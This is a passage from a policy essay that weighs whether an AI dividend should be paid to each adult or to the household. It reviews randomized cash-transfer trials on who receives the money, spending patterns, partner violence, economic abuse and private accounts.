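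Lundberg, Pollak and Terence Wales studied the change in a 1997 article. They looked at spending on clothing because a researcher can usually tell whether an item is for a man, a woman or a child. After the reform, families spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. The economists concluded that British couples had not been pooling their income.

The reform's effect is hard to isolate because the payee changed for everyone at about the same time, while much else in Britain, including women's employment, was also changing. In 2005, Julie Hotchkiss found that couples without children, who received neither the old allowance nor the new benefit, had also shifted their spending towards women's clothes, so the reform can't have been the whole cause. Her comparison is less useful for judging the effect on children's clothes, which childless couples rarely buy. Jennifer Ward-Batts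 replied in 2008 with records of individual households, where the 1997 article had used averages for groups of families. She again found that the reform changed how families divided their budgets, and again rejected pooling. The shift in spending towards children seems fairly secure, but it is harder to say how much of the shift towards women's clothes came from the reform.

Money in a mother's account does not automatically go to the children, either. Laura Blow, Ian Walker and Yu Zhu studied later variation in British child benefit, when the payee stayed the same, and estimated in 2012 that as much as half of an unexpected extra pound went on alcohol. They attributed this not to neglect but to parents already protecting spending on children from good and bad surprises, so that a surprise mostly changes what the adults buy. A rise in an AI dividend after a good year for AI companies would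 be a surprise of this kind.

### Pensions in South Africa and school payments in Mexico

In the early 1990s, South Africa extended its old-age pension to the Black population on generous terms. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65, and by 1993 the pension paid about twice the median income per person in rural areas. More than a quarter of Black children under five lived with a pensioner. Esther Duflo found in 2003 that when a woman in the household received the pension, girls' weight for their height rose by more than one standard deviation, enough to move a typical girl past about a third of her peers. Boys gained little, and she found no similar effect for pensions paid to men.

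This is among the largest payee effects reported, but the payments weren't assigned by lottery. Duflo had to compare homes that had an eligible grandmother with homes that had an eligible grandfather or neither, and such homes can differ in other ways. The payees were also mostly grandparents, so the result concerns three-generation homes, not how a couple divides money. That could make it more useful for a dividend that every adult receives, since many homes contain adults who aren't partners.

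Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers if their children attended school and the family went to health checks. The government introduced it in randomly chosen villages first, but it always paid mothers, so there was no group of fathers to compare them with. Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene studied families' spending instead. Poor families normally spend a smaller share of their budget on food as their income rises, but food's share didn't fall under Progresa, even though the payment came to about 20 percent of an average family's income. They suggested that giving the money to mothers raised the share by about as much as the extra income lowered it. Armand and colleagues list similar findings from urban Mexico, Colombia and Ecuador.

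Progresa also required mothers to attend health talks, which could have raised food spending no matter who received the cash. In a later article, Attanasio and Lechene tested the collective model's prediction that anything that shifts bargaining weights should change spending on different goods in the same ratio. They compared the effect of the payment with the effect of having more relatives in the village than one's spouse. The ratios were similar enough that they could not reject the model. This supports their reading, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Mexico had paid fathers.

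### Four trials that drew lots for the payee

Researchers in Kenya, Morocco, Burkina Faso and North Macedonia did pay some mothers and some fathers at random. They gave out money on quite different terms:

| Country | Divided at random between payees | Payment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 393 couples | $404 or $1,525 in total, adjusted for local prices | None |
| Morocco | 259 school districts | About 5% of household spending, for two school years | An attendance rule in 179 districts, an education label in all |
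| Burkina Faso | 60 villages | About 7% of household spending, for two years | School attendance and clinic visits in 30 villages, none in the others |
| North Macedonia | 84 municipalities | About $240 a year, in quarterly instalments | Attendance at secondary school |

Outside Kenya, every eligible family in the same place had the same type of payee. Neighbours share harvests, shops and schools, so their outcomes tend to be similar. A trial with thousands of families in 60 villages therefore has much less statistical power than one of the same size that randomizes each family separately.

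In Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. Its staff spoke in private to the spouse chosen to receive the money and had that person register for a mobile-phone money account. About nine months after the first transfer, families that were paid spent $36 a month more than comparable families in the same villages, who spent $158. The paid families' possessions and savings were also worth $302 more.

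Which spouse received the transfer made little measurable difference. Families spent $2 a month less and had $79 less in assets when the wife was paid, but both gaps could easily be due to chance. Food security, health and education were slightly better when the wife was paid. Haushofer and Shapiro caution that the comparison could pick up only relatively large effects. The standard error on monthly spending was about $10, so the trial could reliably detect a payee effect only if it was $29 or more, which is four-fifths of the effect of the money itself. Even if payments to husbands had raised spending by $48 a month and payments to wives by $24, the trial would have had about a one in three chance of finding no significant difference. The groups also differed by chance before anyone received a transfer, when couples assigned to a female payee were spending $28 a month less than the others.

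Two gaps were significant, but only at the 10% level. People in homes where the wife was the payee scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on psychological well-being, and the wives scored 0.17 higher on an index of empowerment, built from their reports of abuse and their attitudes to it. According to *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the difference in well-being came largely from lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Neither gap remains significant after correcting for the eight outcomes that the researchers tested at once. Wang, Qiu and Luo (2019), in *Impact of unconditional cash transfers*, independently re-analysed the data and reproduced the results, including the comparison between wives and husbands. Their work makes a coding mistake unlikely, but it doesn't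 increase the number of couples in the sample.

GiveDirectly also noticed that recipients typically withdrew the whole balance as soon as it arrived, so an account in the wife's name gave her control over collecting the money but perhaps little control over it afterward.

**Morocco.** *Turning a Shove into a Nudge* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) has much better statistical power. It evaluated a government payment to parents of children aged 6 to 15. The education ministry had planned to pay fathers, because men in rural Morocco usually handle the money and go to the weekly market. The researchers persuaded the ministry to pay mothers in half of the participating districts.

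At the end of the second year, 73.7 percent of children in districts without the programme were attending school. Where fathers received a payment without an attendance rule, the rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. Where mothers received it on the same terms, the rate was another 0.4 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the trial, the household survey could have detected a payee effect as small as 1.7 points, and the researchers' visits to schools could have detected one as small as 0.9. Any effect of the payee on attendance was therefore small compared with the effect of the programme.

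It is less clear whether the mothers controlled the cash. Parents had to show an identity card to collect it at a post office or from a travelling cashier. Of the designated mothers, 33 percent usually went alone, 14 percent went with their husbands and 40 percent went with someone else from the household. About 70 percent of the designated fathers usually went alone. Benhassine and colleagues say that, given this, the similar results for mothers and fathers may not be surprising, but they add that Moroccan women often help to decide what the family buys.

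In Morocco, about 89 percent of households in the mothers' districts had a woman registered as the recipient, in line with the design. Nobody measured how much of the money husbands took afterwards. These figures don't support the claim by Armand and colleagues that the assignment of payees essentially failed because husbands appropriated the transfer. The Moroccan results therefore give a precise estimate of what happens when a government changes the name on the payment, but only a rough idea of what happens when a mother has money she can spend as she likes.

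**Burkina Faso.** In *Evidence from a Randomized Evaluation of the Household Welfare Impacts...* (2016), Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga report a trial in which who was paid affected some outcomes, though not always in the direction that supporters of paying mothers expect. Payments to mothers raised school enrolment by 13.8 percentage points from a base of 38.3 percent, and payments to fathers raised it by a similar amount. They calculated that $100 spent on payments to mothers produced 0.40 years of school attendance, compared with 0.29 years for fathers, but the trial can't rule out that the real effects were equal. In *Alternative Cash Transfer Delivery Mechanisms*, they found that conditional payments raised routine clinic visits for young children by about as much whichever parent received them.

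In 2009, when the harvest was poor, payments to fathers improved young children's weight and height for their age more than payments to mothers did. In 2010 the harvest was better, and neither kind of payment had a measurable effect on weight or height for age. Families in which the father was paid also owned more livestock and grew more peanuts, the main cash crop, but their children worked more hours than the children of paid mothers. By the second year, a blood test showed less inflammation in young children whose mothers had been paid, while parents reported less illness only where fathers had been paid.

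Akresh and colleagues attribute the nutrition result to local custom. Fathers in the region are responsible for providing food, as men and women confirmed in discussion groups after the trial, so a father with extra cash in a hungry year spends it on food. This is plausible and fits the separate spheres model, in which custom assigns each partner different expenses. But the trial covered many outcomes in two different years, with 30 villages on each side, so chance alone would produce some differences in both directions. The safest lesson is that the assumption that paying mothers is always better "should be questioned or at least nuanced", in the words of a World Bank blog.

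**North Macedonia.** The most direct evidence against pooling comes from a national programme for families on social assistance with a child of secondary-school age. The government paid the mother in half of the municipalities and the registered head of the household in the other half. The head was the man in about nine out of ten couples. Armand and colleagues surveyed couples with a child of eligible age when the programme began, and about 830 such couples two years later.

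Families spent about the same in total under both rules, but Armand, Attanasio and colleagues (2020) report that paying mothers raised the share of the budget spent on food by 4 to 5 percentage points. There was no such gap before the payments began, when food took 55 percent of these families' budgets. Families with little to spend on food also moved to a more nutritious diet.

Social assistance for a family of five or more was about 4,500 denars a month, and the school payment was 12,000 denars a year. A family living on these alone would have had 66,000 denars a year to spend. Moving 4.5 percent of that to food means about 3,000 denars, a quarter of the school payment. The effect on families that changed payee was probably larger, because the estimate compares all eligible families and only 72 percent took part. If the others didn't change their spending, the shift among participants was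 around 6 percentage points.

The surveys don't record who ate the food. Spending on clothes, tobacco and alcohol also seemed to fall when mothers received the money, but those differences faded once the researchers accounted for family characteristics. So the trial shows that the choice of payee changed what couples bought, but it doesn't show how much better off the mothers were.

In a companion study, Ingvild Almås and three of the same researchers offered Macedonian women a choice between money for themselves and a different sum for their husbands, and measured how much the women would give up to receive the money themselves. A wife in a couple that fully pools its money should always take the larger sum. Women who lived where the programme paid mothers gave up less than women who lived where it paid household heads. The natural explanation is that a woman who already controls some money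 values an extra payment in her own name less.

### Wages and cash in one person's account

An Indian trial tested the effect of whose account receives the money more directly than any of these. The government guarantees rural families paid work on public projects, and the wages often went into an account that the husband controlled, even when the wife had done the work. In 197 village clusters in Madhya Pradesh, Erica Field and her co-authors gave some women their own bank accounts. Some of these women were also trained to use them, some had their wages deposited in them directly, and some had both.

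"On Her Own Account" (2021) reports that women who received direct deposit and training worked more, both on public projects and in private jobs, than women who received only an account. Three years later, they were also more accepting of women's paid work and saw their communities as more accepting of it. An account had less effect if wages weren't deposited into it or its owner didn't know how to use it.

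The result on work shouldn't carry over to dividends. A woman whose wages go to her husband gets little from an extra day of work, and paying her directly raises her reward. A dividend arrives whether or not she works, so if anything, it lets her work less.

In the largest recent American trial of regular cash, both recipients and their partners worked less. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payment came to $12,000 a year, the same as each dividend in the example of the invented couple. Eva Vivalt and her co-authors reported in 2024 that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. The recipients' partners, who had received nothing in their own names, cut their hours by a comparable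 amount.

The researchers estimate that each dollar of the payment reduced the recipient's other income by at least 12 cents and the whole household's by at least 21 cents, so roughly 9 cents of the household's reduction came from other people in the home. The simplest explanation is that recipients shared the money, at least enough for their partners to work fewer hours. This is consistent with pooling, but a partner with little bargaining power could also gain some free time from a payment that the recipient otherwise controlled completely. The trial can't test pooling because no couple was assigned to have the partner receive the $1,000 instead.

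If an AI dividend pays every adult, a couple receives two payments, and each partner responds to both. Estimating the dividend's effect on employment by multiplying the fall in a recipient's own hours by the number of adults would leave out how people respond to their partner's payment.

Other recent trials in rich countries don't settle whether it matters who is paid, because of who took part. In a German basic income trial, whose results were published in 2025, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as many hours as the comparison group, but the trial recruited only people who lived alone. Baby's First Years, an American trial, gives low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month. In 2025 its researchers reported no significant gains in development at age four among children whose mothers received the larger payment. Since all the recipients were mothers, the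 trial can't show what fathers would have done with the money, but its results are a reason not to expect a modest payment to help children much just because their mother receives it.

### Why the results differ

The governments of Morocco and North Macedonia both paid poor parents in connection with their children's schooling, and trials in both countries chose at random which parent received the money. The Moroccan trial mainly measured school attendance, which the money was meant to support, while the Macedonian trial measured how families divided their whole budget. A condition or label can steer both parents towards the same purchase, so that the payee's own wishes affect only how the family spends the rest.

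The Moroccan programme strongly labelled its payments as money for education. Headmasters enrolled families at the school, and the flyers showed children at their desks above a slogan about keeping the child's seat filled. In the first year, about half of the parents believed that attendance was compulsory, whether or not their version of the programme required it. By the end, parents in all versions had a higher opinion of the local school. A father who has heard from the headmaster that the money is for education may behave much as a mother would.

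School attendance is also a good that parents share, so moving money between two parents who both pay towards it may change nothing. Food in a very poor household is partly shared too, though a family can buy different food for different people. The British researchers found their effect in clothes, which are usually bought for one person. Many trials record only household totals or outcomes for children. A trial can therefore show no payee effect on schooling even if the choice of payee has a large effect on what each parent can buy.

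The size and duration of payments probably matter too, though these programmes don't show a neat pattern. Kenya's payments were the largest relative to what families lived on, but they produced no clear payee effect on spending. They were also one-off, and families knew it, whereas child benefit in Britain was a permanent entitlement and the Macedonian payment recurred as long as a child stayed in school. This difference fits Chiappori and Mazzocco's view that changing power between spouses takes a long commitment or a very large sum. However, there are only a handful of cases, and the Kenyan comparison was too imprecise to be strong evidence either way.

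Local custom affects both what a payee does with money and whether they keep it. A Moroccan mother who goes to the post office with her husband is in a different position from one who goes alone, and a father in Burkina Faso has a duty to provide food that a father elsewhere may not have. This is a reason to distrust any general rule about what mothers do with money. Akresh and colleagues cite systematic reviews from 2012 that found the evidence for paying mothers weaker than most people believed, once they looked only at well-designed randomised studies. Later trials have mostly found the same for children's schooling. They have done less to weaken the case that couples don't fully pool their income, and the best evidence for that still comes from North Macedonia.

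### From one payee to two

These payee trials all compared paying the whole amount to the wife with paying it to the husband. A universal individual dividend would give each partner half. If the payee effect grows in proportion to the wife's share of the money, as in the formula for the invented couple, then moving from paying the husband everything to paying each partner half should have half the effect measured in Macedonia, or 2 to 2.5 percentage points of the budget for a payment of similar relative size. The effect could be larger if the first money a person controls matters most, as the Macedonian women's choices roughly suggest.

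If the alternative to individual payment is sending a household's dividend to the husband's account, these trials are a reasonable guide to the direction of the change. They are not a reasonable guide if the alternative is a joint account that both partners use, because none of the trials included one.

An AI dividend would have no conditions and probably no label beyond its name, so Kenya and the American trial are closer models than Morocco. Without the conditions and labels that led mothers and fathers to behave alike, parents would be freer to spend the money as they wished, and differences between payees could be wider than in the school programmes. There is no good reason to expect better school attendance simply because mothers receive their own dividend, since payments to fathers worked about as well in the two trials that tested the payee's effect on schooling most directly.

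A dividend on the scale of Sanders's fund would affect most American couples too little for a survey to detect. Two payments of $1,030 would add 3.4 percent to a $60,000 income, less than the 5 percent in Morocco, and many couples have two wages and already share expenses. The Macedonian families had little money of their own, and many depended on social assistance that went to the head of the household, usually the husband. Some American couples are in that position now, with one earner or none. If AI removes many jobs and dividends replace the wages, many more would be, and the Macedonian result would be a better guide to their behaviour than it is today.

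## Control of money and violence between partners

Most of the payee trials measured what families bought. But a family can buy more food while one partner still has to ask the other for bus fare. Campaigners for individual payment are concerned about this dependence, including in relationships where asking is dangerous.

Economic abuse means controlling a partner's ability to get, use or keep money and other resources. The psychologist Adrienne Adams and her colleagues built a 14-question scale to measure it and tested the scale with women at American domestic violence services. *The association between intimate partner violence type and mental health*, a study of migrant women in Spain, describes the scale's two parts, economic restriction and economic exploitation. Restriction limits a partner's access to money. The questions cover, for example, whether a woman's partner made her ask him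 for money and whether he kept her from going to work. Exploitation is taking or using a partner's resources by force, pressure or fraud, such as pushing her to hand over her savings or borrowing in her name without permission.

If both partners' dividends go into partner B's account, B can restrict partner A's access to money by handing over little or nothing. Paying A's dividend into A's own account makes this harder, but B could still take the money from A. The separate account helps A only if B finds it harder to take the money than to withhold it.

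Coercive control, a broader term that the sociologist Evan Stark popularised in 2007, is a pattern of monitoring, isolating, threatening and humiliating a partner that takes away their freedom to run their own life. England and Wales made it a crime in 2015. It often includes controlling money. *Specialist Financial Counseling for Women Affected by Domestic and Family Violence*, an Australian study, notes that economic abuse often occurs alongside physical and sexual violence, makes it hard to leave, and sometimes continues after separation, when an ex-partner refuses to pay child support or shared debts.

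Estimates of how common economic abuse is vary with the questions asked and who answers them. Australia's statistics bureau interviewed about 12,000 adults from randomly selected homes in 2021–22. It estimated that 16 percent of women and 7.8 percent of men had, since the age of 15, experienced economic abuse by a partner they lived with. About two decades ago, a Swedish survey asked 7,000 women about a single behaviour, and 10 percent said a current or former partner had denied them influence over the family's finances. *Men's Economic Abuse Toward Women in Sweden*, which cites that survey, adds that most large studies of partner violence ask one or two questions about money or none, and that researchers have no agreed measure. These figures cover past as well as current abuse, so fewer people would be experiencing economic abuse when a dividend arrived.

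Figures are much higher among women who have already sought help. *Examining the impact of economic abuse on survivors of intimate partner violence*, a review of 35 articles, lists two groups of women using American domestic violence services in which 99 and 96 percent reported economic abuse. Among 1,823 women who called the US national hotline, 52 percent said that a partner had forced or tricked them into debt. These figures suggest that economic abuse is usual in violent relationships, but they give little indication of how many relationships are violent.

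### How a payment can raise or lower the risk

The effect of a payment on violence between partners depends partly on what the violent partner gains from the violence. Hidrobo, Peterman and Heise (2016), in *The Effect of Cash, Vouchers, and Food Transfers on Intimate Partner Violence*, distinguish three motives in the economic literature. Expressive violence is used to release frustration. Instrumental violence is used to control what the victim does or how the household uses its money. Extractive violence is used to force the victim or the victim's family to hand over money.

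A payment can reduce expressive violence by easing the shortage of money that couples fight about. This holds whichever partner receives the payment, as long as some of it goes to shared expenses such as rent.

It can also make leaving more affordable, which strengthens a partner's position even if they stay. Much depends on the rules, as the example of the invented couple shows. B earns $36,000, and each partner receives a $12,000 dividend. Suppose they divide their spending by the same formula as before, A could count on $6,000 a year from relatives and benefits after leaving, and B would pay no support.

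| Who receives the two dividends | A's spending if A stays | A's income if A leaves | What A loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dividend | $10,800 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| B, even after A leaves | $18,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Each their own throughout | $22,800 | $18,000 | $4,800 |
| B while they live together, each their own afterwards | $18,000 | $18,000 | $0 |

A household dividend that stays with B makes it more expensive for A to leave than no dividend. A government would presumably register A as a new household eventually, but A would have to get through the weeks or months before the first payment. With an individual dividend, A loses the same $4,800 by leaving as with no dividend, but has $18,000 to live on instead of $6,000, which may be the difference between renting a room and staying. The last row looks best for A, but it leaves A with no money of their own during the relationship,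 and so no way to save a deposit.

In a 2010 study of Californian hospital records, Anna Aizer found that assaults on women fell as women's wages rose relative to men's. She attributed about 9 percent of the fall in domestic violence between 1990 and 2003 to the narrowing wage gap. Most of the women in such data did not leave their partners, so the finding fits the idea that better options outside a relationship protect people who stay in it.

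The other two motives could instead increase violence. A partner who uses violence to stay in charge may use more of it when an independent income weakens his position. A partner who uses it to get money has more to gain when there is more money to get. Gustavo Bobonis and two co-authors found a hint of this last motive in a 2013 study of the Mexican programme that began as Progresa and paid mothers. Women in families that received it were 40 percent less likely to suffer physical abuse, but more likely to receive violent threats that their husbands did not carry out, and a threat can be enough to get the money.

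So theory does not settle whether a payment makes its recipient safer. In *Theoretical Underpinnings and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Cash Transfers*, Baranov, Cameron and colleagues (2021) put the existing theories into one bargaining model and find that the predicted effect can be positive, negative or ambiguous, depending on how the economist models violence.

### Trials that measured violence

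The Kenyan trial in which GiveDirectly paid a randomly chosen spouse is the closest thing to a direct test. *Income Changes and Intimate Partner Violence*, a working paper (Haushofer, Ringdal and colleagues, 2019), reports that payments to women, averaging $709, reduced physical violence by 0.26 standard deviations and sexual violence by 0.22. Payments to men reduced physical violence by 0.18 and did not reduce sexual violence.

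About 70 percent of the fall in physical violence therefore happened even when the husband received the money. With only 393 couples in the payee comparison, the remaining gap between 0.26 and 0.18 could easily be due to chance. The result for sexual violence is better evidence that the payee matters.

Haushofer and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory in which husbands use physical violence to extract money but dislike using it. A husband who has money of his own then has less reason to hit his wife. In this theory, husbands commit sexual violence because they want to, not to get money, so making them richer gives them no reason to stop. Strengthening the wife's position would reduce sexual violence, and only payments to her do that. The theory fits the results, but the researchers built it to explain them, so the results aren't an independent test of the theory.

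Physical violence also fell, by 0.16 standard deviations, among women in the same villages whose families received nothing, which is harder to explain. Perhaps husbands copied their neighbours, or quarrelled less when the village had more money. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between neighbours because it comes from comparing paid villages with unpaid ones, where families were selected later and on slightly different terms.

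**Ecuador.** In 2011 the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, ran a six-month programme for Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians in seven towns. It chose the neighbourhoods by lot, then drew lots again to decide which parts of them received cash on a bank card, supermarket vouchers, or rice, lentils, oil and tinned fish. Each transfer was worth $40 a month, about 11 percent of a family's normal consumption. The programme aimed the transfers at women. Hidrobo and colleagues analysed interviews with 1,226 women, who were questioned only when alone. Controlling behaviour and physical or sexual violence fell by 6 to 7 percentage points, or 19 to 30 percent of their usual level.

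All three kinds of transfer reduced violence by about the same amount. If husbands had been using violence to get hold of the transfers, cash should have reduced it less than food, since cash is easier to take and to spend on something else. Women were also more likely to have sole control of food (60 percent) than of cash (50 percent). Hidrobo and colleagues conclude that husbands weren't using violence to extract resources. But every recipient had to attend monthly nutrition classes, and the comparison group had none, so the trial can't separate the effect of the transfers from the effect of the classes, which brought women together outside the home.

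Cash transfers can reduce partner violence even when they mostly go to men. *Cash transfers, polygamy, and intimate partner violence* (2020), by Heath, Hidrobo and Roy, evaluates a national programme in Mali that mostly paid male heads of household, in a region where nearly 40 percent of households were polygamous. In polygamous households, physical violence fell by 7.2 percentage points and emotional violence by 12.6. The programme had little effect on violence in other households.

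The wives gained little control from the transfer. According to a summary by CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, they mostly did not receive the money, had no say in how their husbands spent it, and did not become more mobile or economically independent. Violence most likely fell because husbands worried less. The researchers warn that paying men may reinforce their authority, and that violence could return to its old level once the payments stop and the worry comes back. A permanent dividend would avoid that return but might reinforce men's authority further.

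Reviews of many such programmes find the same tendency. CGIAR's *Cash transfers and intimate partner violence (IPV) in low- and middle-income settings* summarises a 2018 review of 22 studies, which found that violence fell in 73 percent of them. Baranov and colleagues combined 14 studies and found average falls of 4 percentage points in physical or sexual violence, 2 in emotional violence and 4 in controlling behaviour. The policy note *Can Safety Nets Reduce Gender-Based Violence?* (2024) describes such effects as comparable to those of programmes designed to prevent violence. J-PAL's *The impacts of economic interventions on intimate partner violence* is less encouraging. It covers 22 evaluations of a wider set of programmes that gave women better access to money or work, and reports that violence fell in nine, did not change in seven and rose in two.

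Some women could be worse off despite an average fall of 4 points. Melissa Hidrobo and Lia Fernald found in 2013 that a different Ecuadorian cash programme increased emotional violence against women who had little schooling but at least as much as their husbands. Manuela Angelucci found in 2008 that small payments to Mexican wives reduced drunken aggression by their husbands, while large ones increased it among husbands with traditional views of gender roles. So even if $40 a month reduces violence, a dividend many times larger may not reduce it more.

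A partner's control can also increase without any change in physical violence. Green, Blattman and colleagues (2015) studied a programme in Uganda that gave poor women a $150 grant and business training. The programme doubled the women's incomes and slightly increased their husbands' controlling behaviour.

Support provided alongside the money may matter too. In *Cash Transfers and Role Models*, a study of 3,000 Kenyan women, Mahmud, Riley and Orkin found that cash together with a workshop on role models and planning reduced violence compared with cash alone, although the workshop alone had no effect. In Bangladesh, Shalini Roy and co-authors found that six to ten months after a transfer programme ended, physical violence was 26 percent lower among women who had also attended regular group sessions on nutrition, but no lower among those who had received only transfers. An AI dividend would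 come without workshops or group sessions, so it resembles the less effective, transfer-only version of each programme.

Almost all of this evidence comes from poor countries, where payments of $40 a month can change what a family eats. For richer countries, *Annual Research Review*, which is mainly about young people's mental health, cites a review in which four of 11 studies of economic policies found significantly less domestic violence. It also cites research linking American tax credits for low-income families to less partner violence. Married couples generally claim these credits on a joint return, so this research supports giving families more money but only weakly supports giving each partner their own.

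The trials are good evidence that regular money reduces violence in poor households on average. The case that it must go to the person at risk is much weaker. It rests mainly on the sexual violence results from one Kenyan trial, the reasoning that people can more easily afford to leave if they have their own payment, and the fact that Malian wives gained no control when their husbands received the money.

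### Why people hide money from their partners

If partners trusted each other and wanted the same things, it wouldn't matter whether one knew what the other had received. Nava Ashraf tested this in an experiment in the Philippines, published in 2009. She gave married people a small sum and let them choose what to do with it. When their choice was private, men put the money into their own accounts. When their wives would find out, men committed it to their own consumption, which their wives couldn't redirect. When the couple had to discuss the choice first, men put the money into their wives' accounts.

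The men hid money because they were not in charge of it, not because men are selfish. In most of these couples the wife managed the savings, and where the husband did, wives hid money too. Secrecy is therefore most likely when a payment goes into the account of the partner with less control.

D'Exelle and Ignowski, in *Intra-household Resource Allocation in Rural Tanzania*, interviewed the husbands and wives in 664 couples separately and asked them to divide an imaginary 200,000 shillings, about $90, between themselves, their spouse and their children. Each person did this twice, once assuming that their spouse knew about the money and once assuming that their spouse didn't. Wives gave more to their husbands and kept less for themselves when they assumed that their husbands knew, but gave the same amount to their children. The change was larger among wives with controlling husbands and smaller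 among those who trusted their husbands more.

D'Exelle and Ignowski suggest that a husband who learned of his wife's windfall could get a share of it without force by threatening to stop giving her money. In their sample, 61 percent of wives said that they received money from their husbands. Everyone would know the size of an individual dividend because the government would announce it. If B normally gives A $300 a month for groceries, B can respond to A's $1,030 dividend by giving $214 a month instead, which would offset A's gain over a year.

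Almås and her co-authors found in North Macedonia that people will accept less money in order to control it themselves. *Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money* (Riley 2024) reports a variant of the same choice in Uganda, where more than half of the married women preferred $2 under their own control to $8 for their husbands.

People can lose money by hiding it from their spouses or relatives. D'Exelle and Ignowski summarise an experiment in India by Carolina Castilla in which spouses could put income into a joint account or hide it in a separate one that earned the couple less. A quarter hid it, and couples lost 24 percent of their potential earnings on average. In Cameroon, researchers found that some people took out loans they didn't need, and paid the interest, so that relatives would think they had no savings. Women in Riley's focus groups said they struggled to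 keep cash for their businesses when their husbands asked for it, and preferred to spend it quickly on something they valued.

Suppose A hides $1,030 a year in cash for ten years because A's partner would see the money on a bank statement. A ends up with $10,300. The same deposits in a joint account paying 4 percent interest would have grown to about $12,370, so the couple loses about $2,070, or 17 percent. A still does better by hiding the cash if A expects to control less than five-sixths of the joint account. Hiding the money is a sensible choice for someone who is planning to leave a violent partner and cannot safely save in the open. A private account that pays interest would avoid the loss.

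### Does a private account work?

Riley tested such an account with 3,000 women in Kampala who had applied for small business loans. A third of them received the loan in cash. Another third received it in cash and also got a mobile-money account, which holds money on a phone, labeled for the business. The last third received the loan in the same kind of account. After eight months, women in the last group had 15 percent higher profits and 11 percent more business capital than women who had received only cash. Women who got an account but received their loan in cash did no better than those who received only cash.

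Women whose loan went into the account still had about $80 there on average during the first week, and they withdrew the money gradually over six months. Very few in either group with an account ever deposited money of their own. This is a reason to pay a dividend straight into a separate account, since most people leave money in the form it arrives in and few would move it into one themselves.

Riley found the largest gains among women who had reported pressure to share, and she infers that money on a phone was easier to keep from relatives. But Fiala, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money"*, found that for most participants the random assignment had not followed the procedure Riley described. They also found that her measure of capital combined inventory and business assets, which she had promised in advance to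 report separately. Measured separately, business assets clearly rose but inventory did not, and the extra benefit for women under family pressure was statistically clear only for inventory. The comment does not overturn the finding that profits rose, but it weakens the claim that resisting family pressure caused the increase.

A second Ugandan trial separated the account from the secrecy. Greco, Gulesci and colleagues (2025), in *(Digital) cash transfers, privacy and women's empowerment*, worked with BRAC, a large development charity, which gave about $50 once to married women in 200 communities and nothing to those in 50 others. Some women received banknotes and some a mobile-money payment. In half of each group, BRAC staff told the husband. In the other half, they promised the woman not to tell him or anyone else. Eight to nine months later, the four groups compared with the women who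 received nothing as follows:

| How the woman received the money | Any partner violence in the past year | Husband's controlling behaviour | Woman's own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, husband told | 12.3 points lower | Somewhat lower, perhaps by chance | No clear change |
| Cash, husband not told | No clear change | Higher than if he was told | No clear change |
| Mobile money, husband told | No clear change | 0.23 standard deviations higher | About 25% higher |
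| Mobile money, husband not told | No clear change | Lower than if he was told | About 36% higher |

The share reporting violence in the past year fell by 12 percentage points, a large drop given that the comparison group's rate was 43 percent before the payments. Physical violence fell by about 40 percent. Only cash that the husband knew about reduced violence, and couples in that group also did more paid work together.

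Mobile money gave women more independence, to about the same degree whether or not their husbands knew about it. Women who received it earned more themselves and had more say in household decisions, but couples shared less of their income. Husbands who knew about a mobile payment became more controlling, as measured by survey questions such as whether a husband insisted on knowing where his wife was or tried to limit her contact with her family. Greco and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between a woman's independence and her protection from violence.

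An AI dividend in each adult's bank account would most resemble the third row, since partners would know the amount but would not see it as joint money. In that group, women gained income of their own, violence did not fall, and husbands became more controlling. This evidence comes from one trial of a single $50 payment, open only to women who had a phone and a registered account. A lifelong dividend paid to both husbands and wives might provoke less resentment, because a husband who receives the same sum has less reason to feel that his wife has gained at his expense, but no trial in this group tested that.

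### When the partner holds the card or the phone

An account in one person's name gives them full control of the money only if nobody else can use it. In Greco and colleagues' trial, 98 percent of the women in the comparison group said at the start that they were the main user of their mobile-money account, but 52 percent said their partner knew the PIN. Most of these husbands probably never misused it, and 43 percent of the women knew their husband's PIN. In an abusive relationship, however, a shared PIN removes most of the protection a separate account is meant to give.

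B can also control A's money without taking over the account. If B holds the bank card, A can't buy anything without asking. If B checks A's phone, B can see every purchase and bank message, so A can't secretly pay a lawyer or a deposit on a flat. B can also plan to stand next to A at the cash machine on the day the dividend arrives, because the date is public.

A regular payment also lets B take more than A's current balance. A lender that sees $12,000 a year arriving in A's account may lend A several times that, and B can make A sign for the loan or apply online in A's name. A still owes the money after leaving, and future dividends go to the lender. More than half of the hotline callers in the American survey had experienced coerced debt of some kind. Even if the government banned borrowing against future dividends, B could still take each payment as it came.

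Even with these failures, a payment into B's account is no safer for A. B can easily withhold money held in a joint account or B's own, but taking it from A's account requires a password, a threat or a lie, and may leave a record that A can later show to a bank or a court. A separate account is partial protection, and probably helps most where B is careless or domineering about money and least where B is already violent and watching A closely.

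It also matters whether separate payment is the default or something A has to request. If couples receive a single payment unless one of them objects, A has to contact the agency without B finding out, but B will notice when the next payment is smaller. That may be the most dangerous time to make the change. If every adult has received their own dividend from the start, A never has to ask, and B can't infer A's plans from an account in A's name.

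## How governments have paid people and households

A government that pays every adult separately needs a list of adults and an account for each, while one that pays households needs a list of homes and a rule for whom to pay in each. Governments usually take these lists from a population register, tax returns or the records of an existing benefit, so people who are missing from those records, or whose lives have changed since the records were made, tend to miss the payment.

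| Scheme | Amount | Account holder |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2020 | ¥100,000 for each resident | Household head |
| Iran, from 2010 | The same monthly sum for each person | Household head |
| South Korea, 2020 | Rises with household size, up to four people | Household head |
| South Korea, 2021 and 2025 | A sum for each person | Each adult |
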